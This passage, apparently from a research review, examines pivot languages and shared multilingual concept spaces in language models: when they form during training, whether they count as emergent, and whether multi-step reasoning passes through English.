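The toy model also leaves out the order of training, which may matter. In Swallow, a version of Llama-2 later adapted to Japanese, Japanese is far more visible in the middle layers than one would expect from its small share of the total text.

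Another possible reason is that English words often have their own tokens, which could make them easier to reach from a shared concept. Stray translations on the web might also contribute, if a French or Chinese sentence is more likely to appear beside an English translation than beside one in any third language. English would then connect the other languages. This is also conjecture. Briakou and colleagues counted only pairs that include English, so their figures can't show whether other pairs are rarer. The Finnish experiment makes the idea somewhat less likely, because adding translations hardly changed the amount of sharing. However, it didn't measure whether the shared space was biased towards English.

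If the words for a concept in several languages are all a distance d from each other, the toy model gives odds of e^( d²(w_i − w_j) ) for language i against language j. In the transcoder study's models with 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% English, the log odds for English against any of the other four languages should therefore be zero at 20% and then rise in the ratio 3 : 5 : 7, whatever the value of d.

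## When in training does the shared space form?

The toy model explains a lean towards English only if the languages already share a concept vector. In a real model, the sharing and the lean could begin at different times. Researchers can look for both by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Nearly all the existing results concern the shared space, because few researchers have decoded the middle layers of half-trained models to see when a pivot language appears.

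### Copying comes before translation

Developers rarely release checkpoints from the earliest part of training, so Körner and colleagues trained their own model for *Copy First, Translate Later*. The model has 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on 37 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. Half of the text was English, and the other half was split equally among French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese.

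The researchers did not deliberately add translations, but they searched the training text for sentences in different languages that happened to match in meaning, whether or not they were next to each other. Their rate ranged from 0.24% for the Chinese-Indonesian pair to 1.61% for the English-Spanish pair, and it stayed about the same throughout training. Every pair that included English had a higher rate than every pair that didn't, a comparison the PaLM figures didn't allow. English pairs may have had higher rates simply because English had eight times as much text as any other language.

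The researchers tested the checkpoints with translation prompts like those in the Llama-2 experiment, using 100 concepts in all 72 directions between the nine languages. The words included verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns, and an answer counted only if the whole word was right. Of the 7,200 word pairs, 77.1% share no tokens, 18.5% share some, and 4.4% are identical, such as "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. A model can get "ala" right by copying it, so only the pairs without shared tokens show that it has connected two languages by meaning.

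| Tokens read | State of the model |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | It often answers with a word from the solved examples (33.6% of answers, the peak) |
| 7.5 billion | It now more often copies the word it should translate |
| 9.5 billion | It repeats words correctly 94.1% of the time and scores above 90% on subject–verb agreement in all six languages tested |
| About 11 billion | First correct translations without shared tokens |
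| 37 billion | 32.1% of all translations are correct |

At the peak of the copying phase, 56.3% of the answers were wrong copies. Some errors were partly copied but still in the right language. When asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model copied the token "irr" and completed it as "irréparable".

Copying and translating seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms. Halving certain attention weights in the first three layers of the final model reduced the number of exact copies from 2,203 to 964, but lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. This is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-2 has separate attention heads for copying and for meaning.

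The 11-billion-token boundary is approximate. Körner and colleagues chose it because the first translations without shared tokens appeared there, and they note that other test words or training text could move it. The model also gained and lost individual translations during training. It translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints, but only 32.1% at the end.

The researchers also tried to predict when the model would first translate a given word pair, using how often each word had appeared in training and how often the two had appeared within 150 characters of each other. Together these counts explained only 8.7% of the variance, and the count of nearby appearances accounted for little more than a third of that. If the model had learned its translations mainly from words that appeared near each other on web pages, that count should have been a much better predictor.

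### The middle layers are ready before the answers are

A checkpoint that can't translate may still have a shared space that its other layers can't yet use. To test this, the researchers built hybrid models by putting the middle layers (10–15) of an earlier checkpoint between the bottom layers (0–9) and top layers (16–23) of the final model, with no further training. If the earlier checkpoint's middle layers already work like the final model's, the hybrid should translate almost as well as the final model.

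The hybrids translated poorly when their middle layers came from checkpoints before 11 billion tokens. Accuracy rose steeply with later middle layers, reaching 90% of the final model's accuracy at 18.8 billion tokens and 98% at 25 billion. The unmodified checkpoints from the same period did worse, so their lower accuracy was not due to their middle layers.

After 18.8 billion tokens of training, the model had been trained on only about 1.2 billion tokens in each language other than English, less than half the amount of Chinese in Llama-2's training text. The two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but Llama-2 evidently had enough Chinese text to develop shared representations.

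The hybrid method can date the shared space too late. The layers of a network adapt to each other during training, so the middle layers at 12 billion tokens might already contain a shared space, but one arranged differently from the one the final outer layers were trained to use. The hybrid would then fail even though the languages were already aligned. The date of 18.8 billion tokens is therefore better understood as an upper bound on when the space formed in this model.

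Other hybrids suggest that the bottom layers matter at least as much. Every combination that included the final model's bottom layers translated better than the unmodified checkpoint, whereas inserting only the final model's middle layers brought no improvement. An early checkpoint may therefore map its input words poorly into the shared space. The researchers believe that the bottom and middle layers develop at the same time, and add that simple word translation may need little processing between the mapping into the shared space and the mapping out of it.

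### Does English take the lead?

Körner and colleagues also applied the logit lens to this model throughout training. For every prompt, they scored the words for the same concept in all nine languages. In a German-to-Spanish task, for example, they could compare the English word's score with those of the French and Japanese words, although the task involved none of those languages.

The scores for all the languages stayed close together through the bottom and middle layers and began to separate only around layer 15. From there, the source word's score rose fastest, though later in training the correct translation overtook it. Among languages outside the task, English scored highest in these upper layers, followed by languages written in the same kind of script as the answer.

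There was no clear English phase like the one in Llama-2. English had a modest lead over the other uninvolved languages, which the researchers attribute to the amount of English in the training text. They don't say when this lead began, and their results don't settle whether the model had a pivot.

One reason is that they averaged *log* probabilities, which can hide a pivot that appears in only some prompts. Suppose the English word has a probability of 50% in one prompt out of five and 0.01% in the other four. The ordinary average is 10%, which would stand out on a chart like those for Llama-2, but averaging the logs and converting back gives only about 0.05%. On a log scale, English would then look fairly close to a language that has 0.01% in every prompt and is never a serious candidate.

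Training may also have stopped too early. Llama-2 was trained on about 54 times as much text, and a model that gets only a third of its translations right may not yet process the rest in a consistent way. The checkpoints are public, so anyone could check whether an English phase appears by plotting ordinary probabilities for single-token words.

The model's translations weakly suggest that its shared space is biased toward English. The model translated into English more accurately than out of it, and this gap opened at about 11 billion tokens and stopped growing roughly halfway through the remaining training. Shared concepts with stronger connections to English words, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would produce such a gap, but so would more practice at writing English. Chinese and Japanese were also somewhat easier as target languages than as source languages. Each made up only 6.25% of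 the training text, so the share of data can't explain this. Körner and colleagues suggest that the distinctive scripts may help.

### EuroLLM and the missing beginning

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, more than the entire nine-language run used. If EuroLLM developed as quickly as the model in that run, its shared space would already have formed by the first checkpoint.

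For most language pairs, patching in a concept averaged over other languages worked at least as well as ordinary prompting across the checkpoints, so the researchers conclude that the shared space forms early. The comparison is less informative at the very first checkpoints because many of the answers were still gibberish.

States averaged over several languages and states from English alone followed similar curves during training, so separate concepts for each language did not come long before shared ones. If the model had started with separate concepts and merged them later, the averages should have failed at first and then improved relative to the English states. However, the checkpoints are so far apart that a separate phase lasting 10 or 20 billion tokens could have begun and ended before the first measurement.

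How well a language connected to the shared space depended on how much training text it had. French and Spanish each made up about 6% of that text, Chinese 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. Ordinary translation accuracy roughly followed this order. When the researchers supplied the concept, the input language mattered much less, but the output language still made a difference. The intervention improved answers in English most, followed by Chinese and then Russian. This suggests that the model had a usable concept before it could express that concept equally well in every language.

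Similarity to a training language can partly make up for a lack of training text. Cantonese was not among EuroLLM's training languages, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. The model largely failed on Welsh and Swahili, which were also missing and have no such close relative in the training mix.

EuroLLM is a poor test of whether the shared space forms on its own, because its developers deliberately added translations to the training data. For the first 90% of training, these mostly paired other languages with English. Predicting such text trains a model to connect every language to English, so an English pivot in EuroLLM would be partly a result of the developers' choice of data. The nine-language model is better evidence because it was trained without deliberately added translations and still learned to translate words that share no tokens.

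In the last 10% of EuroLLM's training, the developers used translations that connect many languages directly. Accuracy improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and Körner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the new translations. But the developers also cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the text and raised the share of high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from 9% to 34.4%. Any of these changes could have helped, and nobody has trained a version with only one of them.

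The researchers repeated the patching test on two larger models, with English as the output language.

| Model | First checkpoint | Result with averages over other languages |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1 billion tokens | Improves during training, but English states work better, especially early on |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | About 48 billion tokens | Works early and continues to improve |
| Apertus-8B | 210 billion tokens | Already works at the first checkpoint and hardly improves |

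OLMo-2 was trained on a corpus that was meant to be English but accidentally included other languages. Its English representations were apparently well ahead at first, and the other languages caught up as the model was trained on more text in them. A shared space that grows around English could easily be biased towards it. However, the test required English answers, which gave English states an advantage from the start. As in the earlier averaging experiments, passing the test doesn't rule out an English pivot.

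### A late change in Apertus

Bayazit and colleagues ran the only study that compares signs of a pivot across the training of several models. They tested ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, on sentences in 21 languages. They used the mixture probe and the raw logit lens, with their 60% threshold for counting pivots.

In OLMo-2, the mixture probe clearly separated the languages from the first checkpoint and changed little afterwards. The lens took longer to settle, with its continuations coming to favour a single language during the first 20–30% of training. Its pivot rate was moderate and rose slowly. Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as an English bias in decoding. That is plausible for a model trained mostly on English, but their pivot rate counts every language other than the prompt's, not just English.

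This is the closest estimate in the literature of when a pivot forms, but it is imprecise. Some pivoting was already present at 210 billion tokens, more than five times the length of the nine-language run. The slow rise afterwards suggests that the lean towards English kept strengthening, at least as the lens measures it.

Apertus changed more abruptly. The results of both probes shifted between about 20% and 40% of the way through the period tested (roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion tokens). Afterwards, both probes gave about 90% of the probability to a single language in the late layers. The checkpoints are 420 billion tokens apart, so a change that looks sharp on the chart could have taken hundreds of billions of tokens.

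Most of this shift happened in the last quarter of the layers, where the model prepares its output, and it made hidden states look more like one particular language, so it was not the formation of the shared space. Patching already worked in Apertus at 210 billion tokens, so the model could evidently use shared concepts long before its late layers became so clearly divided by language.

The mixture probe may also keep a different number of directions at each checkpoint, which could change its results even if the languages relate to each other as before. This can't easily explain the shift in Apertus, because the logit lens results changed at the same time and don't depend on those directions. The two probes' results still differed on which language was dominant, most of all in Apertus.

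### BLOOM moves from language to meaning

Before these models were available, researchers who wanted to study multilingual training mostly had to rely on BLOOM, whose developers released between four and eight checkpoints for each model size. In *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024), Zeng, Han and colleagues ran translations of 100 Bible verses through checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. For each verse, they recorded the activity of the neurons in the feed-forward networks of all layers and compared these patterns by cosine similarity. They calculated two scores:

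language score = sim( same language, different verse ) − sim( different language, different verse )

meaning score = sim( different language, same verse ) − sim( different language, different verse )

Suppose the average similarity is 0.7 for different verses in the same language, 0.6 for translations of the same verse and 0.5 for different verses in different languages (invented numbers). The language score is then 0.2 and the meaning score 0.1, so sharing a language makes two verses more alike than sharing a meaning does.

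During training, the language score fell and the meaning score rose. The model also got better at reading a story in one language and choosing the right ending in English. Neither score can be used to detect a pivot, because both treat all languages equally and would change in the same way whether the languages moved towards English or towards a neutral point.

Zeng and colleagues also looked for neurons that were unusually important for one language, and found fewer of them as training went on. When they switched off the English neurons in the finished model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by 22% on English text but by only 3–5% in the other eight languages. If BLOOM depended on English to process those languages, one might expect a larger rise. But the test is weak because the selection favoured neurons that were more important for English than for other languages,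 so it probably missed any that represent English words during the processing of every language.

The Arabic neurons also give reason to doubt the method. Switching them off raised perplexity by at least 47% in every other language, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of this effect as minor. At least some of the supposedly language-specific neurons are evidently used for other languages too.

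A second BLOOM study, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) by Riemenschneider and Frank, examines whether the same neurons come to represent the same concept in different languages during training. According to the researchers, the closest earlier work is by Blevins and colleagues (2022), who measured how well checkpoints of the encoder XLM-R performed tasks such as identifying parts of speech and sentence structure in different languages.

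They chose 200 word senses and collected sentences with and without them, then machine-translated the English sentences into the other languages. For each neuron, they measured how well its activity picked out the sentences containing a given concept, such as a house or an earthquake. This gave one list of neuron scores per concept and language. If the same neurons respond to "house" and "casa", the English and Spanish lists should correlate.

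In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the correlations were fairly weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger after 400,000. Languages with the same script tended to have similar lists. Shared tokens can't fully explain this, because the lists also tended to be similar for Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related languages that each have their own script.

Over the same period, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language of a hidden state fell, except in the last layers. At step 1,000, the classifier did well at every layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dipped around layer 14. Most of the decline happened after step 100,000.

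Riemenschneider and Frank conclude that the model first builds separate representations for each language and later merges them. This seems to conflict with the EuroLLM results, where separate concepts did not clearly come first. But a weak correlation early in training doesn't necessarily mean that "house" and "casa" have separate neurons. If few neurons respond reliably to houses in any language at step 1,000, the lists are mostly noise and will not correlate. Comparing lists from two halves of the English sentences would show how strong the correlation could have been at that point.

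The researchers explain the merging as compression forced by limited capacity. The timing fits that explanation, but the effect of model size doesn't. Zeng and colleagues compared fully trained BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the larger ones had higher meaning scores and lower language scores. If limited capacity were the main reason for sharing, the smallest model should have shared the most.

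At a stage of training when BLOOM's languages had become aligned, Riemenschneider and Frank selected neurons that responded to a concept in Spanish text. When they manipulated these neurons while the model was writing, it produced coherent text about the concept in English, not Spanish. The neurons evidently represented the concept without specifying Spanish as the output language. The result suggests that BLOOM writes in English by default, which is a weaker claim than that it uses English as a pivot in its middle layers. In the finished model, the logit lens shows no clear leading language in those layers.

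## Is the pivot language an emergent property?

Researchers call a property of a language model "emergent" for at least four reasons: nobody specified it, nobody could have worked it out from the model's parts, it appears only in large models, or it appears suddenly during training. A property can meet just one of these criteria. The shared concept space can also meet different criteria from the lean towards English within it.

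### Did anyone specify it?

In the loosest sense, a property is emergent if neither the training objective nor the designers specified it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists emergence in this sense among the common claims about language models, with analogical and legal reasoning as examples.

Llama-2's pivot language meets the criterion for emergence, since nobody designed the model to have one. EuroLLM is a less clear case because its developers deliberately added translations to its training data.

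This criterion is too easy to meet. Next-token training specifies nothing about the middle layers, so any pattern there would count as emergent, even a neuron that responds only to semicolons.

Krakauer and colleagues propose a stricter test, reserving the word "emergence" for cases where a few large-scale variables predict what a system does without the details underneath, much as we can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. One of their candidates is a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board, though they consider the evidence incomplete.

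The shared concept space is a reasonable candidate for an emergent property by this standard. When Dumas and colleagues swapped hidden states between translation prompts, two variables, the concept and the output language, were enough to predict Llama-2's typical answer. But the simplification is only partial, because classifiers can still identify the input language from the middle layers of many models. The lean towards English is a weaker candidate, because it describes where concepts lie relative to words and doesn't replace many details with a few variables.

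### Is it only a bias in the training text?

On a deflationary view, a pivot language is just an inherited bias if we can predict it from the mix of training languages. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English, so its middle layers lean towards English, and on this view nothing else needs explaining.

Krakauer and colleagues make a general argument of this kind, though they don't discuss pivot languages. They distinguish complex structure that arises from simple parts following simple rules, as in a quartz crystal, from structure that "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, extract from a complex environment. If extensive training "programs" a property into such a system, they would hardly call that property emergent.

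The usual reply is that the mix of training data determines which language becomes the pivot, but not whether the languages share a space. A model trained on 90% English and 10% Chinese could still process the two in separate regions, and Chinese prompts would then never pass through English-like states. The transcoder study supports this reply because its models shared features in nearly the same pattern whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of their training text.

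*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, goes further and calls shared reasoning "a fundamental architectural property" of language models rather than merely an artifact of English dominance. "Architectural" is too strong, because the training text clearly matters. OPT, a family of transformers trained mainly on English, mixes languages very little. Holmström and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model scored only 0.15, while the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model scored 0.25.

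The arrangement of meanings in the shared space is probably inherited too, because human languages have similar structure and even separately trained models share this arrangement. But only joint training gives every language the same orientation. The deflationary view therefore explains much of the lean towards English, but not why a single model aligns its languages.

### Can anyone predict it without training the model?

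Philosophers often use a more demanding definition. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules for a system's parts and the system's external conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. One pattern of five cells, the "glider", moves one square diagonally every four steps, so we can predict without running the game that it will move 1,000 squares in 4,000 steps on an otherwise empty grid. Another five-cell pattern, the "R pentomino", throws off debris and gliders so irregularly that he knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it.

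For a language model, the parts are its parameters and the rule is the update that training applies to them. The external conditions are the starting values and the training text, and simulation means training the model. The question is whether the pivot could be predicted without running the training, as the glider's movement can be predicted without simulation, or only discovered by running it, as with the R pentomino's growth.

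It is easy to guess that a model like Llama-2 will pivot through English, but guessing correctly is not the same as deriving the result. The guess is harder when the mix of training languages is more balanced, as in LLM-jp, whose stronger pivot depends on the language of the answer. No known formula predicts that English should lead in layers 41–70 of the largest Llama-2 rather than in another range.

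Bedau's definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not whether anyone has found one. This makes weak emergence very hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) and others that the definition can describe only the limits of our knowledge, whatever Bedau intended. Baker's *Emergence and Simulation* examines whether simulation can be clearly distinguished from other methods.

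Pivot languages illustrate this boundary problem. Suppose researchers train a 178-million-parameter model on Llama-2's mix of languages, and its pivot matches that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They have run a simulation, but of a system about 390 times smaller. If the pivots of small models reliably predict those of large ones, training the small model looks more like a shortcut than like Bedau's step-by-step simulation.

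The leading language in a very lopsided mix is therefore probably not weakly emergent. The layers in which it appears and how strongly the model favors it might be, but nobody has shown this. Showing it would also reveal little about pivots in particular, because Bedau thinks weak emergence is found in all complex systems.

### Does it appear only in large models?

Machine-learning papers often use the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. For example, Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

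The lean towards English doesn't follow this pattern. It appears in all three sizes of Llama-2, and in some newer families it is stronger in the *smaller* models. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the answer options in the prompt's language with their English translations:

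log [ p( options in the prompt's language ) / p( options in English ) ]

In the middle layers, English was more probable than the prompt's language in Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the prompt's language was more probable from layer 22 onwards, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models move away from the shared space into regions for individual languages. Their measurement supports only the narrower claim that larger models lean less towards English words. A hidden state can be closer to a Chinese word than to an English one and still represent a concept shared by both languages. Each prompt also listed the options in its own language, so part of the difference could come from larger models copying those options earlier. Either way, the result is the opposite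 of what we would expect if the pivot appeared only at scale. Few studies have examined models with far fewer than 2 billion parameters, so those models might still lack a pivot.

The shared space is a better candidate for an emergent property, but the evidence depends on the measure. Holmström and colleagues scored five sizes of BLOOM with both the mixture measure, which uses only the directions PCA keeps, and the neighbour measure, which uses the full hidden state.

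| BLOOM parameters | Directions kept by PCA | Mixture measure | Neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 billion | 2 | above 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1.7 billion | 2 | above 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 2 | above 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 7.1 billion | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The mixture measure shows low sharing at 560 million parameters and high sharing at 1.1 billion and above, a jump that Holmström and colleagues call a capacity threshold. The neighbour measure, which they consider more reliable, shows sharing rising gradually. The apparent threshold coincides with the drop from 20 directions to two, so it probably reflects the flaw in the mixture probe.

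Other models also make a general size threshold unlikely. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters has a neighbour score of 0.35, about the same as BLOOM with 3 billion. Instruction tuning raised the smallest BLOOM's mixture score from 0.21 to 0.84 and its neighbour score from 0.25 to 0.37 without adding any parameters. In XGLM, the neighbour score rose to 0.44 at 4.5 billion parameters and then fell to 0.24 at 7.5 billion. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared how models handle subject–verb agreement across languages and also found no single trend with size. Similarity increased with size in some families but levelled off or barely changed in others.

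### How a smooth drift becomes a sudden switch

The BLOOM results illustrate a more general objection to claims of emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that sharp jumps often come from how researchers score a model's output. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

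accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sharp upturn in accuracy on the whole answer. Zhong and colleagues also scored Japanese words by multiplying token probabilities, so longer words could make a pivot seem to appear more suddenly.

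A score that records only which option ranks first can produce an even sharper jump. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When they rescored the LaMDA models' answers using the probabilities, the jumps they had examined disappeared.

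Recording which language ranks first in a middle layer gives the same kind of score. In the invented example below, the log probability of the English word rises by 0.3 at every checkpoint, and that of the Chinese word falls by 0.1. The last two columns show on how many prompts English would rank first if the difference between the two log probabilities were normally distributed across prompts around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 1.

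| Checkpoint | log p(English) | log p(Chinese) | Difference | First on average | English first, similar prompts (0.2) | English first, varied prompts (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | Chinese | 0% | 16% |
| 2 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −0.6 | Chinese | 0% | 27% |
| 3 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −0.2 | Chinese | 16% | 42% |
| 4 | −2.1 | −2.3 | +0.2 | English | 84% | 58% |
| 5 | −1.8 | −2.4 | +0.6 | English | 100% | 73% |
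| 6 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 | English | 100% | 84% |

The difference grows by 0.4 at every step, including between checkpoints 3 and 4, where the leading language changes only because the difference crosses zero. With similar prompts, the share with English first jumps from 16% to 84%, while with varied prompts the same drift makes the share rise gradually. The pivot rate used by Bayazit and colleagues is a score of this type.

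*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule. If Z is a continuous score for a model of scale s, and the test records a success when Z exceeds a threshold τ, then the reported ability is

A(s) = P( Z(s) > τ )

which can change sharply even when Z changes smoothly. Here Z is the difference between the two log probabilities, τ is zero, and s can stand for training time as well as size.

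Which language ranks first matters even less in a middle layer than in a final answer, because the model doesn't pick a token there. A middle layer where English leads by 0.2 differs very little from one where Chinese leads by 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the objection doesn't show every jump is an illusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two sets of exam questions by the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. For pivots, the objection means that a change in the leading language isn't enough to establish a sudden change inside the model.

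### Does it appear suddenly during training?

To count as abrupt, a change should be much faster than the changes before and after it when measured on a continuous scale at closely spaced checkpoints. No study has shown such a change in the lean towards English. The closest evidence comes from OLMo-2, where the pivot rate rose slowly after the first checkpoint.

Holmström and colleagues report "abrupt phase transitions" for the shared space. In BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters, the mixture measure rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. The neighbour measure also jumped over this interval, so flaws in the mixture measure can't fully explain the rise. But the researchers had no checkpoint in between, so the change could have taken a few hundred steps or all 90,000, which is 15% of the 600,000 steps their checkpoints cover. SmolLM3, a more recent model, already had a mixture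 score of 0.81 at its first checkpoint, so any transition happened before then.

The nine-language model trained by Körner and colleagues has checkpoints that are much closer together. Its middle layers became usable mostly over about 42 of the 200 checkpoints, which is fast but not a sudden jump. The test also counted only whole words as correct, which can make a gradual improvement look steeper.

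*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) suggests how to make a stronger case. It found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and argues that no single choice of metric could produce them all. A comparable test for pivots would track both the difference in log probability between English and the target language and the similarity between the full hidden states of translations. If both changed sharply at the same few checkpoints, the shared space and the lean towards English would probably have formed together. If only the similarity changed sharply, the shared space would have formed first and drifted towards English later.

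## Does multi-step reasoning pass through the pivot language, and does it change the answers?

Most of the evidence for a pivot comes from prompts with one-word answers, such as the translation of "fleur". A maths problem in Swahili takes several steps, and a model can do some of them in its hidden states and write others out. Anyone can see which language the written steps are in, but researchers have to infer the hidden ones.

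The language of a model's written reasoning doesn't have to match its internal pivot language. A model could write its reasoning in French while its middle layers lean towards English. A model with no pivot could also write in English simply because most of its maths training was in English.

### Answers that form before the model writes them

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where a model works out an answer before writing it down. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They used problems from MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages, and from translations of AIME, a much harder maths competition.

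The researchers had the model write its full reasoning in the language of the problem, then kept only a fraction of the sentences and made the model give a number immediately. If the number is right but doesn't appear in the remaining text, the model must have worked it out in its hidden states, remembered it or guessed. Let a(r) be the accuracy with a fraction r of the reasoning, and g(r) the share of those correct answers that were already visible in the text. The *latent reasoning score* is

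LRS = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and g is 0, 0.5 and 1, with none, half and all of the reasoning. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.6, but the latent reasoning score is 0.2, because many of the correct answers could have been copied from the text.

The table shows results for the largest model on MGSM. The last column gives the share of correct answers that came before the number was visible, calculated by dividing the score by the area under the accuracy curve.

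| Language | Area under accuracy curve | Latent reasoning score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is stronger in languages with a lot of training text, but the last column suggests that the difference may simply come from how many problems the model solves in each language. The model solves far fewer problems in Swahili than in English. When it gets a Swahili problem right, though, it is at least as likely as in English to have reached the answer before the number appears in the text.

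With no written reasoning, the model solved about 20% of the problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. On AIME, hidden reasoning almost disappeared, with a score of 0.06 in English and at most 0.04 in any other language.

Some of the early answers came from memory. The researchers changed one number in each MGSM problem that a model could solve without written reasoning. Within ten attempts, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones, although the old answer was still correct in about 10% of cases. When the researchers reworded the problems instead, the model solved 81% of the English ones and 83% of the Swahili ones, so it had not just memorised the wording.

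The latent reasoning score also depends on when a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was more accurate in English than the model in the table but had a latent reasoning score of only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer in the first 20% of its reasoning and then kept reasoning, which lowers the score even if the model did just as much of the reasoning in its hidden states.

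### Is the hidden reasoning in English?

Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. Within each model, the curves for the 11 languages were very similar, which suggests that the model does much the same computation in all of them. The curves can't show whether that computation passes through English, though, because the answers are numerals such as "24", which are the same in all these languages.

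The claim of an English-centred pathway is based on a second measurement, the cosine similarity between hidden states at the end of the shortened reasoning when the same problem is given in English and in another language. The hidden states were most similar to English for languages with a lot of training text, including Chinese and Russian, which use other scripts. They were less similar for Japanese and Telugu.

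The model's states for two languages might be similar just because both led to the correct answer, so the researchers also looked at problems the model got wrong. German remained about as close to English on those problems. Thai was closer to English when the answer was right, and Swahili was relatively far from English either way. The researchers also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, and German was more similar to English.

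This comparison favours English, because the average for German includes distant languages such as Swahili and Telugu. Comparing German–English with German–Spanish would be fairer. The study provides good evidence of shared computation, but it shows only that closeness to English accompanies reasoning in some languages. The researchers didn't change any hidden states to test whether the reasoning depends on that closeness.

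### The language of the written reasoning

Reasoning models often switch away from the language of the question. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's output was in the same language as the question, using MGSM in the same 11 languages. The rate was 94% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 56% for QwQ-32B and 27% for Qwen-3-8B in its reasoning mode.

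To prevent such switches, Liu and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a phrase in the desired language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Reason in Your Language* that this kind of control makes the answers less accurate. Training can also discourage switching. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, and reported a slight loss of performance. Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages within one piece of reasoning helps or hurts.

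None of this requires a pivot in the hidden states. Reinforcement learning favours whatever writing leads to correct answers. If a model has learned more maths from English text, it may start writing in English even if its concepts are equally close to every language. Making it write in Swahili would reduce its accuracy for the same reason.

### Right answer, wrong language

*LinguaMap* distinguishes correct answers in the wrong language from incorrect answers in the right language. The study tested Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B on MGSM and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with instructions in either the question's language or English.

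| Test and instructions | Qwen, right language | Qwen, accuracy | BLOOM, right language | BLOOM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, same language | 45.2% | 51.8% | 68.0% | 15.8% |
| MMLU, English | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| MGSM, same language | 65.6% | 66.6% | 34.0% | 0.7% |
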